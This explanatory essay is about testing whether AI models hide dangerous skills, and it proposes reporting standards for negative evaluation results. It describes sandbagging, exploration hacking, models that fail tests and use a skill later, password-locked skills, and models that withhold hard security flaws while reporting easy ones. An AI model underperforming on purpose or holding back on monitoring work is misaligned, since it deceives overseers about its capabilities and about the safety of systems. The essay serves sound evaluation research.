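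Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models with and without training against harmful requests, and uses their findings in its release decisions. In describing this access, Anthropic does not mention letting evaluators fine-tune the models. A government institute that could not fine-tune them could not use the method Taylor and colleagues recommend. Jang and colleagues note that researchers at the UK institute have also written about the need to guard against exploration hacking.

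### Revealing a skill and teaching one

Training may give a model a dangerous skill it did not have before. Redwood Research warns that countermeasures against exploration hacking "could accidentally teach the model things it didn't previously know", which would distort an estimate of what the model could already do.

Suppose training exposes the skill in 90% of the models that have it and teaches it to 40% of those that don't. With the same 30% starting estimate, a success means only a 49% chance that the model had the skill before training. The trained model has the skill, but evaluators can't tell from the success alone whether training exposed the skill or taught it.

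In OpenAI's biology tests, part of the improvement came from removing refusals and part from new ability. Wallace and colleagues also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps separate the two effects. The hacking exercises needed no such comparison because the original model had never refused them.

The amount of training also helps show whether a model already had the skill. Ten worked examples can get a model to use what it knows but are unlikely to teach it a whole field. Evaluators could also train a comparison model that they are confident lacks the skill. If it improves as much on the same examples, the training is probably teaching the skill rather than drawing out one the model already had. Honest models improved in the auditing game too, so an evaluator who took every gain as proof of sandbagging would wrongly accuse many of them.

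The difference matters more for a model whose weights stay private than for an open-weight model, because a misuser could train the open-weight model too. Developers may deliberately leave dangerous skills out of training. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's weaker performance in hacking and biology partly to Anthropic's "avoiding relevant training". If evaluators then taught the skills to a copy, the copy's score would overstate what the released model could do, and they would have to guard or delete the copy. OpenAI did not release the weights of the versions it had trained for biology and hacking.

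### Misuse and the model's own aims

An evaluator worried about misuse needs to find only the skills that misusers could bring out. If the evaluator has tried every method available to misusers, with at least as much expertise and money, and still failed, misusers will probably fail too. That holds even if the model has the skill, because a model that hides it from the evaluator will usually hide it from misusers as well.

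OpenAI's study suits this purpose because its simulated attacker had a stated budget and could not build a new model, and because the researchers considered what an attack would be like in practice. They thought someone searching published software for flaws might be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

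The evaluator may still underestimate some misusers. A specialist weapons programme may have examples of good work that the evaluator lacks. If the weights are public, people can keep trying for years with better methods. Taylor and colleagues add that someone could train a model to defeat the tests. That person might have a password that unlocks the skill at once, so the evaluator would need a much better method to match them.

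An evaluator who is worried about the model's own aims has a harder job, because the model can use its skills without anyone drawing them out. It can fail every test and use a skill later, when it has a reason to. It may also be able to do more by itself than the most capable misuser could get it to do. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how likely training is to expose a skill that the model is deliberately hiding. Training is probably less likely to expose such a skill than one that earlier training merely left unused.

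Some skills matter mainly for this second purpose. Redwood Research gives the example of a model playing the attacker in a sabotage test. The model may know a plan that all its copies could follow without communicating, but not follow it during the test. People can't demonstrate such a plan because they have no copies of themselves to coordinate with.

The model might also hold back on work meant to keep it under control. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous skill to avoid restrictions from holding back on tasks such as security review and monitoring. It studies models that report easy flaws in a program but withhold the hard ones. Withholding those flaws could mislead people into thinking both that the program is secure and that the model is unable to attack it.

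### What a negative result should come with

A reader can't weigh the statement "we trained the model and it still failed" without knowing what the evaluators did. A useful report of a negative result would include:

- the exact skill and level in question, and whether the concern is misuse or the model's own aims. For misuse, it would describe the access, expertise and budget of the people the evaluators have in mind;
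- which version of the model they tested, whether it still refused some tasks, and what tools it had;
- whether they trained it on the tested skill, and if so on how many examples, from whom, and how closely these matched the test;
- for reinforcement learning, the number of attempts and successes;
- whether the training damaged the model's other abilities;
- what any safe substitute leaves out;
- their estimate of how often the same procedure would have exposed the skill if the model had it, and the evidence for that estimate.

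OpenAI's study covers much of this, including the attacker's budget, the source of the training data and the likely shortfalls, but it does not estimate how often the method would miss a hidden skill. Other reports acknowledge the problem without quantifying it. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) includes a caveat about its tests of sabotage skills under the heading "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

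Evaluators could roughly estimate the chance that their procedure would expose a hidden skill by training copies of the same model to hide a comparable skill and having a separate team apply the full procedure to them. If the team recovered the skill in 18 of 20 copies, that would suggest a 90% chance. They should repeat this with several ways of hiding the skill, because some are much easier to undo than others. The estimate would probably be too high for a model that hides a skill for its own reasons, so a report concerned with that case should use a lower figure and explain how the evaluators chose it.
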